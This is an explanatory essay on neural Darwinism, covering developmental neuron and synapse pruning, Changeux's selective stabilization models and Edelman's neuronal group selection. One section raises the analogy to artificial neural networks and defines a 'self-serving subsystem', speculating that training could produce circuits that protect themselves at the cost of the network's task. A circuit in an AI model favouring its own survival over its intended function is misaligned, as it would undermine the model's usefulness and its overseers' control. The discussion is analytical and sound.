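# Neural Darwinism as an Analogy for Training Neural Networks

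## Overproduction, pruning and the idea of selection in the brain

Neural Darwinism is the idea that a brain takes shape partly by selection. A developing brain forms more nerve cells and connections than the adult will have, and on this view activity and experience determine which ones last. The name comes from a 1987 book by the American biologist Gerald Edelman, whose theory of neuronal group selection is one of the two main versions. The other is the French neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux's theory of selective stabilization, which dates from the 1970s. Both are forms of selectionism, the view that experience selects among structures that already exist.

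The theories concern living brains, but they suggest an analogy for artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, which also start out disordered and become useful through training. The analogy raises the worry that if parts compete to survive, the winners will be the parts that are good at surviving, which may not be the ones that do most for the whole. Whether this has ever happened in a brain is a factual question, and answering it requires some vocabulary, some figures, and a definition strict enough to rule cases out.

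### Neurons, synapses and Hebb's rule

A neuron is a cell that specializes in passing on electrical signals. Its branching dendrites receive signals from other neurons. When enough signals arrive close together, the cell fires, sending a brief pulse down a single long fibre, the axon, to other neurons or to a muscle. The junction between an axon and the next cell is a synapse. A pulse makes the receiving cell more likely to fire if the synapse is excitatory and less likely if it is inhibitory. Williams and Herrup (1988), in *The Control of Neuron Number*, estimated that a human brain contains about 85 billion neurons, and a later revision raised the figure to between 95 and 100 billion. A typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has about 10,000 synapses, according to Cziko's *Brain Evolution and Development*, a book chapter that argues for the selectionist view.

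Synapses differ in strength, which is how far one pulse pushes the receiving cell towards firing. In 1949 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the synapse between them grows stronger. Modellers often write this rule as Δw = η × x × y, where Δw is the change in strength, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving cells, and η is a small constant that sets the rate of change. The change depends only on the activity of the two cells that the synapse joins.

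Pruning removes synapses, axon branches or whole neurons that formed earlier in development. It is a more drastic change than weakening a synapse, because a weak synapse can grow strong again under Hebb's rule, while the brain has to grow a new synapse to replace one it has lost.

### How many neurons die

In one of the best-known counts, reported by Cziko, the embryologist Viktor Hamburger found more than 20,000 neurons in one part of a chick embryo's spinal cord and only about 12,000 in the same part of the adult, a loss of some 40 percent. The review *Motor neurons and the generation of spinal motor neuron diversity* cites Hamburger for the same percentage loss among motor neurons, the cells that control muscles. It describes an early phase of cell death that happens without any signal from outside the spinal cord, and a later phase in which a cell's survival depends on signals from the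 tissue its axon has reached.

The share of neurons that die during development varies widely. Williams and Herrup compared retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, across species. About 80 percent of these cells die in cats, 60 to 70 percent in rats, mice, rhesus monkeys and humans, and 40 percent in chickens. None die in fish and amphibians. Even within a single species, some populations of neurons die off completely while others lose no cells, and Williams and Herrup concluded that there is "no meaningful average incidence".

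Estimates of cell loss can disagree even for one tissue in one species. Wong (2025), in *Activity-dependent regulation of cortical cell numbers*, estimates that the mouse cortex loses about 13 percent of its pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons) and up to 40 percent of its interneurons (inhibitory cells that regulate their neighbours) within ten days of birth. Another recent review, *Mechanisms of brain overgrowth in autism spectrum disorder with macrocephaly*, gives 30 to 40 percent for both kinds of cell. The interneuron figure therefore looks fairly secure, but the pyramidal cell figure is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

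These numbers alone are not evidence of selection, because cells can also die on a fixed schedule. Williams and Herrup note that in nematode worms, a neuron's death is predetermined and does not depend on what other cells do. A mutation that blocks these deaths leaves the worm with 20 percent more neurons. Such worms move, mate and lay eggs normally, but they have 15 to 30 percent fewer offspring, perhaps because neurons use a lot of energy. Showing selection requires evidence that the surviving neurons differed from those that died in a way that explains their survival.

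That evidence exists for some populations of neurons. Wong and colleagues watched interneurons in living mice and found that the less active ones were more likely to die. When the researchers made interneurons more excitable, more of them survived. Growth also matters, so experiments on what causes elimination need a fuller treatment than this. Harvard Medical School's *Abnormal Neurons Are Surprisingly Common in the Developing Brain, Study Finds* describes a human example from research published in October 2026. The researchers read the genomes of 1,526 single neurons from 16 people, looking for copy number variants, which are stretches of DNA that a cell has wrongly duplicated or lost. Between 13 and 46 percent of neurons in the developing brain carried them. The great majority of these cells disappear around the time of birth, probably because the damage interferes with forming synapses.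 If so, competition benefits the whole brain here by removing faulty cells.

### How many synapses disappear

Peter Huttenlocher, a neurologist at the University of Chicago, made the classic counts of human synapses. For *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979), he counted the synapses in one layer of frontal cortex tissue from 21 normal brains, from newborns to people aged 90. Adults between 16 and 72 had about 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre. Newborns were already in the adult range, though their synapses looked immature. Density then rose to a peak about 50 percent above the adult mean at one to two years of age, and fell by about a third between ages 2 and 16.

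The timetable varies by region. Huttenlocher and Arun Dabholkar later found that synaptic density in the auditory cortex peaked at three months and leveled out at about age 12 (UChicago Medicine, *Connections in brain provide clues to learning*, 1997). In the frontal region, it peaked at three and a half years, later than in the 1979 counts, and declined until mid-adolescence.

For years these counts supported the belief that pruning is over by the end of puberty, although Huttenlocher had only one brain from anyone between 15 and 32, that of a 19-year-old. To fill this gap, Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, counted dendritic spines, the small protrusions on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. They examined the prefrontal cortex of 32 people who had died at ages from one week to 91 years, and the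 counters did not know whose brain they were looking at. In childhood, spine density was two to three times the adult value. In one class of pyramidal cell it peaked between two and a half and seven years. It then fell gradually through adolescence and the twenties, and reached the stable adult level only around age 30.

The main comparison has only eleven brains from people aged 15 months to 28 years, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The evidence that the decline ends late is stronger, because almost everyone over 30 had significantly lower densities than the younger group.

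Huttenlocher counted synapses per unit of volume, and this density can fall without any loss of synapses if the tissue around them expands. The review *Pyramidal cell development* points out that the classic counts did not correct for growth of the cortex, cell death or changes in myelin, the fatty insulation around axons. Petanjek and colleagues provide stronger evidence of loss because they counted spines per length of dendrite, and the dendrites of these pyramidal cells reach roughly their adult length in the third year of life. A fall in spine density after that age therefore means that spines have been lost.

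The fall is still the net result of gains and losses. In *Dendritic compartment-specific spine formation in layer 5 neurons underlies cortical circuit maturation*, Egashira, Ke and colleagues (2026) mapped spines across whole neurons in the mouse cortex. During adolescence, most parts of the cell lost a modest share of their spines, while one stretch in the middle of the main dendrite gained many and ended with over ten times the density of the sparsest stretch. The human counts come from side branches and from dendrites at the base of the cell, so they would have missed a similar gain on the main dendrite. Overproduction followed by loss is well established as an overall trend, but that doesn't mean every part of every neuron loses connections at once.

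### Selection, instruction and the example of antibodies

Cziko gives a reason to doubt that genes alone determine the brain's connections. The human cortex has perhaps 10^15 synapses, while the genome has only about 3.5 billion "letters" of DNA. This comparison is only suggestive, because a genome could encode general wiring rules without listing each connection. However, genetically identical water fleas have the same number of neurons but differ in their synapses and branches, so genes evidently leave some detail open.

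Experience could supply that detail by instruction or by selection. A tailor who cuts a suit to a customer's measurements works by instruction. A shop that stocks fifty sizes works by selection, because the suits are made before the customer arrives and the customer only chooses the one that fits. The two methods may fit the customer equally well, and someone who sees only the finished suit may be unable to tell which was used.

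Immunologists also had to decide whether the body makes antibodies to fit or selects them from ones it already has. An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular foreign molecule, such as part of a virus. Selection turned out to be closer to the truth. By shuffling pieces of genes, the body produces an enormous variety of immune cells, each with its own antibody, before any invader arrives. An invader binds to the few cells whose antibodies happen to fit, and those cells multiply and release their antibody in quantity. Niels Jerne and Frank Macfarlane Burnet developed this account in the 1950s. Earlier, the body's ability to make antibodies even against synthetic chemicals that no ancestor ever met had suggested that they were made to fit. In 1940, the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that the antibody folds itself around the invader and so takes on a matching shape.

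Edelman shared a Nobel Prize in 1972 for research on the chemical structure of antibodies. This work helped to show that the variety of antibodies comes from the make-up of the proteins themselves, not from moulding by the invader. The immune system can therefore recognize things it has never encountered, without any advance information about them. A young animal has to sort an unfamiliar world into objects and events with much the same lack of information, and Edelman came to think that the brain might solve this problem in a similar way.

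The immune system shows that selection can produce a precise fit that looks like instruction, but it does not show that brains work this way. The two systems differ at an important step, because a successful immune cell copies itself, while mature neurons, as Williams and Herrup stress, cannot divide.

### Training an artificial network

An artificial neural network contains many numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each simple unit affects the next. A weight is roughly analogous to the strength of a synapse. Training starts from random weights. The network receives an example, such as a sentence without its last word, and produces an answer. A formula then calculates the loss, a score for how wrong the answer is. Calculus gives a slope for every weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in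 the direction that lowers the loss, by the rule new weight = old weight − η × slope, where η is the step size. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The computer repeats this over a vast number of examples until the loss stops falling much. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights but doesn't delete any.

### What would count as a self-serving part

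The comparison with brains matters because competition between neurons might favour traits that do not help the animal. If a neuron survives pruning by being active or by keeping its synapses, any trait that keeps it active will help it survive. If this has produced parts of the brain that promote their own survival, training might do something similar in an artificial network. A circuit, meaning a set of connected units that together perform an identifiable function, might then shape the network's behaviour in ways that protect the circuit but make the network worse at its task.

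"Looking after itself" is a loose phrase, and almost any healthy organ does so in some sense. A self-serving subsystem, as the term is used here, is a part that passes four tests:

1. One can identify it as the same part over time.
2. It raises its own survival, size or influence.
3. It does so at a cost to the whole.
4. It persists because it has that effect.

The list doesn't require the part to have wants or plans. The fourth test excludes accidental harm, where a part gains by harming the whole but lasts for an unrelated reason, for instance because nothing happens to remove it.

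A malignant tumour passes the tests. Doctors can follow it from one scan to the next, it grows and draws in its own blood supply, and it harms the patient. It also persists because of what it does, as the cell lines that divide fastest and best escape the body's defences make up more and more of the tumour. A runner's calf muscle is also recognizable over the years, and with training it gets bigger and takes a larger share of the body's blood and food, but it fails the third test because it helps the runner run better.

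On present evidence, the more active interneurons in Wong's mice are more like the muscle. Their activity helps them outlast quieter neighbours, which satisfies the second test, but the survival figures don't show that this harms the mouse.

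## Changeux's theory of selective stabilization

In the early 1960s, Jean-Pierre Changeux was a doctoral student of the biologist Jacques Monod in Paris, working on an enzyme that becomes less active when a particular small molecule binds to it. In the model that Monod, Jeffries Wyman and Changeux published in 1965, the protein switches between a few shapes on its own, and the small molecule holds it in the shape it fits best. Changeux, in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, calls this a "Darwinian" selection of shapes, as opposed to instruction. Under instruction, the molecule would push the protein into a new shape. Like Edelman, who had worked on antibodies, Changeux studied selection among molecules before he looked for it in the brain.

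In 1970 Changeux read Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* and thought it attributed too much of brain development to heredity. He also disagreed with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had studied how early experience affects the visual cortex and held that experience confirms an existing pattern of connections. Changeux suggested that the brain first forms too many connections, which vary from one individual to the next, and that activity then selects among them during sensitive periods. As he acknowledges, the idea of competition between developing connections goes back at least to the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899. Nobody had yet turned it into a general mathematical theory.

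Changeux was partly motivated by the mismatch between the size of genomes and the complexity of nervous systems. In a 1979–80 lecture course, described in *Communications cellulaires*, Changeux (1980) noted that a fruit fly has only 24 times as much DNA per nucleus as a bacterium, yet it builds a nervous system of about 100,000 neurons. Later gene counts made the mismatch clearer. Changeux (2012), in *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions*, points out that mice and humans both have 20,000 to 25,000 genes, while a mouse has about 40 million neurons and a human 50 to 100 billion. As with Cziko's comparison of synapses and DNA, general wiring rules in the genome could account for the mismatch. Changeux himself attributes it to a few genetic changes that prolonged the growth of connections after birth, which gave the environment more time to act on them.

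### The three states of a synapse

Changeux, the mathematician Philippe Courrège and the geneticist Antoine Danchin published the theory in 1973, as *A theory of the epigenesis of neuronal networks by selective stabilization of synapses*. Epigenesis here means development in which genes and outside events together produce the result. In their formalism, a synapse can be in one of three states. A labile synapse works but is not yet permanent. A stable synapse works and lasts. A degenerate synapse no longer transmits anything. The theory permits three changes of state:

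- labile to stable, when the synapse becomes permanent;
- labile to degenerate, when it is lost;
- stable to labile, when a permanent synapse becomes open to change again.

A stable synapse therefore cannot disappear without first becoming labile, and a degenerate synapse cannot come back.

Whether a labile synapse survives depends on the activity of the cell that receives its signals. This target cell adds up the signals from all its synapses over a period of time, and its overall activity acts back on each synapse, so that some become stable and others degenerate. Unlike Hebb's rule, this process determines whether a synapse exists, and the outcome for each synapse depends on the other signals that reach the target cell.

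During development, axons grow towards their targets, guided by molecules on cell surfaces, and branch more than they need to. The young neurons fire spontaneously, and later sensory input adds to this activity. The activity stabilizes some of the new synapses and eliminates others. More axons then arrive and the process repeats, with each round building on the last.

Changeux used the term "genetic envelope" for the limits that genes set on this process. Genes determine the types of cell, the routes of the axons, the maximum number of connections, the period when synapses are labile, and the rule by which activity stabilizes or eliminates them. They do not determine which labile synapses will survive. The theory thus gives heredity a large role, but its validity depends on whether activity determines which synapses survive.

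### Different wiring, same behaviour

Changeux and his two coauthors also derived what they called the theorem of variability, according to which networks with different connections can have the same relation between input and output. Suppose that two neurons, A and B, both fire whenever a light comes on, and that both have labile synapses on a third neuron, C, which makes the animal turn away. If only one of the two synapses survives, the animal turns away from the light whichever one it is. An experimenter could tell the two outcomes apart by stimulating A alone, but not by watching how the animal reacts to light.

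The theorem mattered to Changeux and his colleagues because it shows how members of a species can behave alike in many ways without their genes specifying the same wiring in each. It also allows chance to affect which synapses survive without making behaviour erratic.

Changeux illustrates the point with *Poecilia formosa*, a fish whose females produce genetically identical offspring. The branches of particular motor neurons differ between these fish, and even between the left and right sides of a single fish, yet the fish all swim the same way. He adds that people speak and think indistinguishably whether their language areas lie in the left hemisphere, the right or both. These cases show that wiring can vary while behaviour stays constant, but not that activity selected the wiring, because slightly random growth would also make genetically identical fish differ.

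The theorem implies that a surviving synapse need not have been better for the animal than the one it replaced. In the example with the light, A and B were equally useful, but only one could survive.

### Nerve endings that share a muscle fibre

Changeux and his co-authors applied the theory to the neuromuscular junction, where a motor axon meets a muscle fibre. It is one of the simplest synapses to study, and the extra nerve endings there are easy to count. According to recordings from 1970 that Changeux cites, three to five nerve endings share each fibre at birth. Only one remains in the adult. In the theory's terms, these endings all start as labile synapses on one target, and one of them becomes stable. Experiments on newborn rats in Changeux's laboratory indicated that activity at the junction controls the loss of the others.

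The 1973 theory did not specify the chemistry. In 1983 Jean-Luc Gouzé, Jean-Michel Lasry and Changeux proposed that the nerve endings compete for a limited supply of a substance, μ, which the muscle fibre makes and passes back to them. When the number of endings is at its peak, the fibre stops making μ, possibly because of the fibre's own activity, and the endings then draw on a fixed stock. Inside each ending, nerve impulses start a reaction that turns μ into a stabilizing factor, s. The reaction is autocatalytic, so it speeds up as s accumulates. An ending becomes permanent when its level of s reaches a threshold.

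A pair of simple equations shows why this arrangement tends to leave one winner. They illustrate the mechanism and are not the published equations:

increase in s at an ending = 0.02 × a × s² × μ

decrease in μ = the sum of these increases

Here a is the ending's activity. Suppose endings A and B are equally active, with a = 1, but A starts with 2 units of s and B with 1. The stock of μ is 10 units and the threshold is 5.

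| Step | μ left | s in ending A | s in ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 10.9 | 2.0 |

At the first step A gains 0.02 × 1 × 4 × 10 = 0.8 units and B gains only 0.2. This lead makes A's reaction even faster. A passes the threshold at step 3, and by step 4 there is too little μ left for B ever to reach it. If the muscle kept the stock of μ at 10, B would also pass the threshold, at step 6. One ending's head start therefore leads to the loss of the other because μ runs short. Greater activity can provide the head start, since an ending with a higher a makes s faster.

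Gouzé, Lasry and Changeux proved that the full model's equations have only one physically acceptable solution, and in their simulations, each fibre kept one ending. The model reproduced the observation that changes in nerve activity can speed up or delay the loss of endings. It also accounted for the finding that, as endings disappear, each motor neuron controls fewer muscle fibres, but the neurons don't necessarily become more alike in how many they control.

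None of this identifies μ, and a model can predict the right outcome even if its chemistry is wrong. The model may also be incomplete. *Presynaptic and Postsynaptic Competition in models for the Development of Neuromuscular Connections* (1993) compares several formal models with the anatomical and physiological findings, and the most successful one combined two types of competition.

Even as an idealization, the 1983 model separates success in the competition from usefulness to the animal. An ending wins by turning μ into s faster than its rivals. The muscle needs one working ending, but the mechanism doesn't select for the one that would serve it best. The winning ending meets the second test for a self-serving subsystem, because it promotes its own survival. It doesn't meet the third, because the fibre still gets its one connection and the model represents no loss to the animal.

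### From connections to pre-representations

In his 1983 book *Neuronal Man*, Changeux extended selection from the wiring of the young brain to adult thought. He took from Hebb the idea that a mental representation, such as the image of a face, is the joint activity of a set of neurons. Changeux proposed that the brain spontaneously produces many such patterns, which he called pre-representations, before and during contact with the outside world. Most fade quickly, but a pattern lasts if it "resonates" with sensory input, meaning that the internal and external activity match and reinforce each other. Selection here acts on patterns of firing, which come and go far faster than synapses do.

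The physicist Gérard Toulouse, the young mathematician and psychologist Stanislas Dehaene and Changeux gave this idea a mathematical form in 1986, borrowing from the theory of spin glasses. A spin glass is a disordered magnet. Some pairs of its atoms have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, and no arrangement suits every pair. In the neural version, each neuron has a state of +1 (active) or −1 (silent), and each pair has a connection J, which may be positive or negative. The energy of a pattern is

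E = −Σ J × s₁ × s₂

where the sum runs over all pairs, and s₁ and s₂ are the states of the two neurons in a pair. The network tends to settle into patterns of low energy, which one can picture as valleys in a landscape. In the well-known memory model that John Hopfield published in 1982, learning digs a valley for each pattern it stores. Toulouse, Dehaene and Changeux started from random connections, so their landscape was full of valleys before any learning.

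Three neurons are enough to show the difference. Suppose the connections between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 2 and 3 are both +1, and the connection between 1 and 3 is −1. Of the eight possible patterns, six tie for the lowest energy, −1, and the other two have an energy of +3. Now suppose experience activates all three neurons together, and a Hebbian rule adds 0.2 to each connection. This lowers the energy of a pattern that was already among the lowest, and of its mirror image with all three neurons silent, to −1.6. The energy of the four patterns that had tied with them rises to −0.8.

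Suppose instead that experience imposes one of the two high-energy patterns, with neurons 1 and 3 active and 2 silent. A change of the same size lowers its energy from +3 to +2.4, still far above the rest. Only a change large enough to reverse the signs of the connections would give this pattern the lowest energy. Real synapses don't normally switch between excitation and inhibition, so learning in a network with this limit can favour some existing patterns but cannot add just any new one. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, quote a later passage in which Changeux and Dehaene also conclude that experience enlarges some existing valleys at the expense of others. In a large spin glass the valleys also fall into families and subfamilies, like the branches of a tree, and the 1986 paper describes learning as pruning that tree.

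A year later, *Neural networks that learn temporal sequences by selection* (Dehaene, Changeux and Nadal, 1987) presented a model that produced behaviour. The paper started from birdsong. Young swamp sparrows sing four to five times as many kinds of syllable as adults need, and drop the surplus as their song settles. The model consisted of clusters of neurons, each standing for about 100 cells, with a cluster for every note. Its basic device was a "synaptic triad", in which a connection from cluster A to cluster B works only if a third cluster, C, has just been active. B therefore detects the sequence C then A, and chains of triads can detect or produce longer sequences.

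Whenever such a connection had recently contributed to B's input, the learning rule changed its maximum strength, W:

new W = 0.75 × W + 0.25 × 13, if B was active

new W = 0.998 × W, if B was silent

A connection's strength, W, can be at most 13. If W is 5, one success raises it to 7, while one failure lowers it only to 4.99, so it takes about 168 failures to undo a success. This imbalance was chosen so that a connection would drop out only if it systematically disturbed the network's activity.

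In simulations with up to 50 clusters, some clusters learned to detect sequences as long as four notes. The network could also learn to produce the repeating sequence 1-2-1-3-1-4, which requires some memory because the note after each 1 depends on the note before that 1. In the version with a separate sensory layer, the spontaneous sequences were nearly random at first. Those that clashed with the song gradually disappeared, and the trained network could fill in missing notes.

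In the most informative simulation, Dehaene and colleagues removed the direct link from note 1 to note 2 and then played the network a sequence beginning 1-2-3. The network inserted a 3 between the first two notes and could learn only this altered version. They concluded that an organism "can not learn more than is initially present in its prerepresentations". This might help explain why young birds learn the songs of their own species more readily than others. The loss of syllables as birds learn is weaker evidence for the model, because a bird that corrected its errors by instruction would also babble at first and drop the extra syllables later.

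### Selection by reward

Resonance explains how a brain might come to recognize what it perceives, but a matching pattern isn't always useful. From 1989, Dehaene and Changeux built models that selected patterns by reward. A pattern in these models lasts only if the resulting behaviour succeeds. Its survival therefore depends on how well the whole organism does, whereas a nerve ending in the 1983 junction model lasts if it converts enough μ.

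In *Hierarchical neuronal modeling of cognitive functions*, Changeux and Dehaene describe how this works in their 1991 model of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule is correct, and the experimenter changes the rule without warning. The model has one cluster of neurons for each rule. The clusters inhibit one another, so only one is active at a time, and chance determines which. The network sorts by the active cluster's rule. If it receives a reward, a chemical signal such as dopamine strengthens that cluster's connections and keeps it active. If it receives a negative reward, all the clusters become unstable, and activity again moves among them at random until another rule succeeds.

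The earlier model simulated tasks with a delay between seeing a cue and responding to it. Without this upper level of rule clusters, the network could still learn a simple matching task, but on others it kept repeating responses that were no longer correct, much as patients with frontal lobe damage do. The card-sorting model added an internal loop that let the network test a response against its memory of past results before acting. A later model was built for the Tower of London, a puzzle in which a player moves coloured beads between rods to reach a target arrangement. The model generated tentative moves at three levels, from overall plans down to single gestures, and an internal evaluation accepted or revised them.

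These simulations show that random variation and reward can together solve such tasks. They are weaker evidence about brains, because the modellers built in much of the solution. In the card-sorting model, the correct rule was always among the few that the network started with, and Changeux and Dehaene call the range of variation "very small". The link to synapses is also tentative. Changeux describes a 2005 simulation in which simple rewards turned a diffuse set of connections into an organized network that could do its task, but he adds that how much reward actually contributes to selecting synapses during development had not yet been established.

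### Can pruning search a large space?

Trying rules at random works well when there are only three. A network that forgets its failures needs three tries on average to find the right rule, and one that remembers them needs two. With a million candidate rules, the averages rise to a million and about half a million. Fernando and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. They describe the search in the reward models as a random walk biased by reward, and doubt that it could learn anything as complex as a language. Changeux had suggested that the brain also forms new hypotheses by recombining sets of neurons, but they object that he gave no mechanism for carrying a useful property of one set over to the combination.

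They raise a related objection to the original theory of synapses. The theory describes a "one-shot game", in which the brain overproduces connections once and then prunes them once. A network with 300 optional synapses has 2³⁰⁰ possible wirings, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, and a single round of pruning settles on one of them. If each synapse is useful or harmful regardless of the others, 300 separate decisions will find the best wiring. In *Multilevel development of cognitive abilities in an artificial neural network*, a 2022 simulation, a network learned to recognize handwritten digits just by stabilizing strong synapses and eliminating weak ones. But if two synapses help only when both are present, a process that evaluates them one at a time may discard each before the other has formed.

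The objection applies more to the simplest diagram of the theory than to the theory itself, which already involved many rounds of growth and selection. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, a more recent restatement, describes successive waves of growth and selection after birth. About half of the adult's 10¹⁵ synapses form in this period, at roughly a million per second. At that rate, they would take about 16 years to form, which is close to the length of human brain development.

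Turnover also continues in adults. Fernando and colleagues accept that if synapses form and stabilize in repeated rounds throughout life, the process is no longer a one-shot game. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* (de Vladar and Szathmáry, 2015) discusses a proposal of this kind by the neuroscientist Michael Kilgard. He proposes that when an animal faces a new task, the relevant part of its cortex grows extra synapses, keeps the useful ones and eliminates the rest. Each round can build on what earlier rounds kept, so the brain doesn't have to find a complete solution in one round. It can also regrow a lost connection, even though a degenerate synapse never recovers.

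If memories are stored in synapses, they could still survive synaptic turnover. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) notes that some dendritic spines last for months, and that in several models a group of synapses preserves a memory for longer than any single synapse lasts.

Speed is a harder problem. De Vladar and Szathmáry argue that growing new synapses takes far too long for a brain to test random connections one after another. Among 10¹¹ neurons there are about 10²² possible one-way connections between pairs, and trying each of them once at a million per second would take roughly 300 million years. A real brain would need less time, because the genetic envelope restricts which neurons can meet and many synapses can be tested at once. Repeated turnover is therefore a plausible way to refine a circuit that already works fairly well, but it doesn't explain how a brain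 finds a good circuit when the first steps towards it bring no benefit. De Vladar and Szathmáry propose that many circuits work on a problem in parallel and that the better ones are copied over the worse, but their model assumes a copying mechanism without explaining it.

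## Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection

Like Changeux, Edelman started from the idea that the brain forms varied connections and then selects among them, but he wanted to explain perception. He also chose a larger unit of selection, the neuronal group, which is a local set of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons that tend to fire together.

Edelman introduced the theory in an essay in Edelman and Mountcastle's *The Mindful Brain* (1978). The essay already included stocks of varied neuronal groups formed during development and two-way signalling between them, which Edelman thought might explain consciousness. The 1987 book, *Neural Darwinism*, worked the theory out at length. Edelman (1993), a review article with the same title, restated it with newer evidence and computer models, and concentrated on perception.

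### Variable brains and an unlabelled world

Edelman developed the theory to explain two facts. The first is that no two brains have the same fine structure. Members of a species share an overall plan, but their axons and dendrites branch and connect differently. The psychologist Karl Lashley remarked on this variation in 1947 but could not explain it. As Edelman points out, no engineer could build a reliable machine from parts that varied so much, yet animals behave reliably. Computers handle mistakes with error-correcting programs, but Edelman objects in an interview for Web of Stories that a brain would need an "unbelievably large" number of corrections. He concluded that the variation must be useful, because selection needs variants to act on.

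Variation between brains doesn't by itself prove that genes leave the details open. In *Brains, computation, and selection*, a critical review of Edelman's 1987 book, Patton and Parisi (1989) object that individuals also have different genes, which might explain why their brains differ. They accept Edelman's conclusion on other grounds, and Changeux's evidence from genetically identical fish also supports this conclusion.

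The second fact is that the world is not labeled. A newborn animal receives light, sound and pressure, but nothing in these signals marks where one object ends or which objects belong together. The animal has to inherit criteria for sorting the signals or create its own. Animals do this well even without language. After seeing a few photographs of fish, for example, pigeons can respond correctly to many new ones. Many of the categories have no essential feature, and a member only needs enough of the typical ones. An animal may also classify the same object differently at different times.

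Edelman took these facts as evidence against the view that the brain is a computer that processes information, but they do not support so strong a conclusion. Patton and Parisi note that an algorithm is a finite set of unambiguous steps, and that Edelman's own computer models consist of such steps. But they credit Edelman with asking how a brain acquires its procedures when nobody programs it, a question that computational neuroscience had largely neglected. Edelman's answer involves three processes.

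### Developmental selection

The first process builds the brain's anatomy before birth and in early life. Cells divide, migrate, stick to one another, extend and retract their branches, and in some regions die in large numbers. Two families of molecules guide much of this. Cell adhesion molecules bind cells to each other, and substrate adhesion molecules bind them to the material between cells. Edelman's laboratory had studied cell adhesion molecules closely.

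Genes control where and when cells make these molecules, but local events, including the electrical activity of the young neurons, also affect the amounts. A small difference in stickiness can change which way an axon branch grows, and chance influences which cells die. According to Edelman, each region therefore ends up with many groups that follow a common plan but differ in detail. Together, these groups form the primary repertoire.

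The word "selection" fits some of these events better than others. Selection occurs when neurons die because they failed to form suitable connections, but an axon that grows in a slightly random direction is only a new variant, on which selection has not yet acted.

### Experiential selection

The second process begins once most of the anatomy is in place. As the animal moves and perceives, some synapses within and between groups grow stronger and others weaker. Circuits that have responded to a signal become more likely to respond to similar ones. The groups that experience has favoured make up the secondary repertoire.

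In Changeux's theory, a synapse that loses the competition degenerates. Edelman's second stage instead changes the strengths of synapses "without major changes in anatomy", so a losing group can remain in the brain and may recover later. Pruning therefore happens mainly in his first stage. The second stage also differs from natural selection, as Edelman acknowledges, because the favoured groups' connections grow stronger but the groups don't reproduce. He calls this strengthening differential amplification.

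The rules for changing synapses go beyond Hebb's. According to Patton and Parisi, a change on the receiving side of a synapse depends on whether other synapses on the same cell are active at nearly the same time. Their influence reaches the synapse as a spreading voltage or through chemical messengers. Change on the sending side follows a separate rule, based on a long-term average of how effectively the cell transmits. Groups also compete for cells, and some grow by capturing them from their neighbours while others shrink or disappear.

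### Reentry

The third process coordinates the different parts of the brain. The cortex contains many maps, which are areas where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points on the skin or in the visual field. Separate visual maps specialize in colour, movement and form. A person who watches a red ball roll past still sees a single object, although no known master map combines its colour, movement and form. Neuroscientists call the question of how the brain combines them the binding problem.

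Edelman's solution was reentry, continuous two-way signalling between groups in different maps along many parallel connections. When a firecracker goes off, for example, the flash excites some groups in a visual map and the bang excites others in an auditory map. Because the two sets are active together, the connections between them grow stronger in both directions. At the next flash, the visual groups send signals to the groups that responded to the bang, whose activity in turn affects the visual groups. Each map thus influences which groups in the other are selected by experience.

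Edelman distinguishes reentry from feedback. A thermostat, which uses feedback, has a fixed input and output and corrects departures from a target temperature, whereas reentry has no preferred direction and no target.

The smallest arrangement of this kind is a classification couple, which consists of two maps joined by reentry. Darwin II, one of Edelman's early computer models, had such a pair. One network detected features of printed letters, such as lines at various angles, and the other responded to how the parts of a letter joined up. Patton and Parisi report that Darwin II showed a limited ability to form categories and extend them to new examples.

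Later simulations addressed binding. In one from 1991, the input was two overlapping patterns of identical bars moving in different directions. The groups that responded to one pattern fired together, and those that responded to the other fired at a different time, so the timing distinguished the two objects. The effect disappeared when Edelman and his colleagues disrupted the reentrant connections. A larger model from 1992, with nine areas for form, colour and motion, could distinguish two or more objects in a scene without any master area. These results show that reentry could solve the binding problem in principle, but not whether real brains solve it this way.

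### Degeneracy

The theory requires neuronal groups that differ in structure but can do the same job, a property Edelman called degeneracy. Degeneracy differs from redundancy, which means having identical copies, such as a car's spare tyre. A bus and a bicycle that can both get someone to work are degenerate, because they overlap on that journey but not on others. If a road closes, the bicycle may get through where a second bus would not. The idea appears in the title of the essay's 1977 typescript, *Group Degenerate Selection and Phasic Reentrant Signaling*.

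A calculation shows why this helps in an unlabelled world. Suppose each group responds to a random 1 percent of all possible stimuli. With 100 groups, the chance that a new stimulus excites none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With 1,000 groups, it falls to about 0.004 percent, and a typical stimulus excites ten groups. The brain can then respond to almost any stimulus, even though no group was designed for a particular one. The ten groups also respond to different sets of other stimuli, so experience can select among real alternatives.

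Changeux's theorem of variability holds that different neural connections can produce the same behavior, but it mainly concerns differences between individuals. In Edelman's theory, a single brain contains different groups of neurons that can perform the same function.

### Why groups and not single neurons

Edelman considered the existence of neuronal groups the theory's central prediction and wrote that the theory "should be discarded" if such predictions failed. He gave several reasons to expect groups. Neurons in the cortex have so many connections to their neighbours that they could hardly act alone. A group can also keep working when some of its cells die or when selection makes one of them worse. Reentry would be hard to arrange between single neurons because axons and dendrites spread widely and overlap, so a signal sent to one place reaches many cells.

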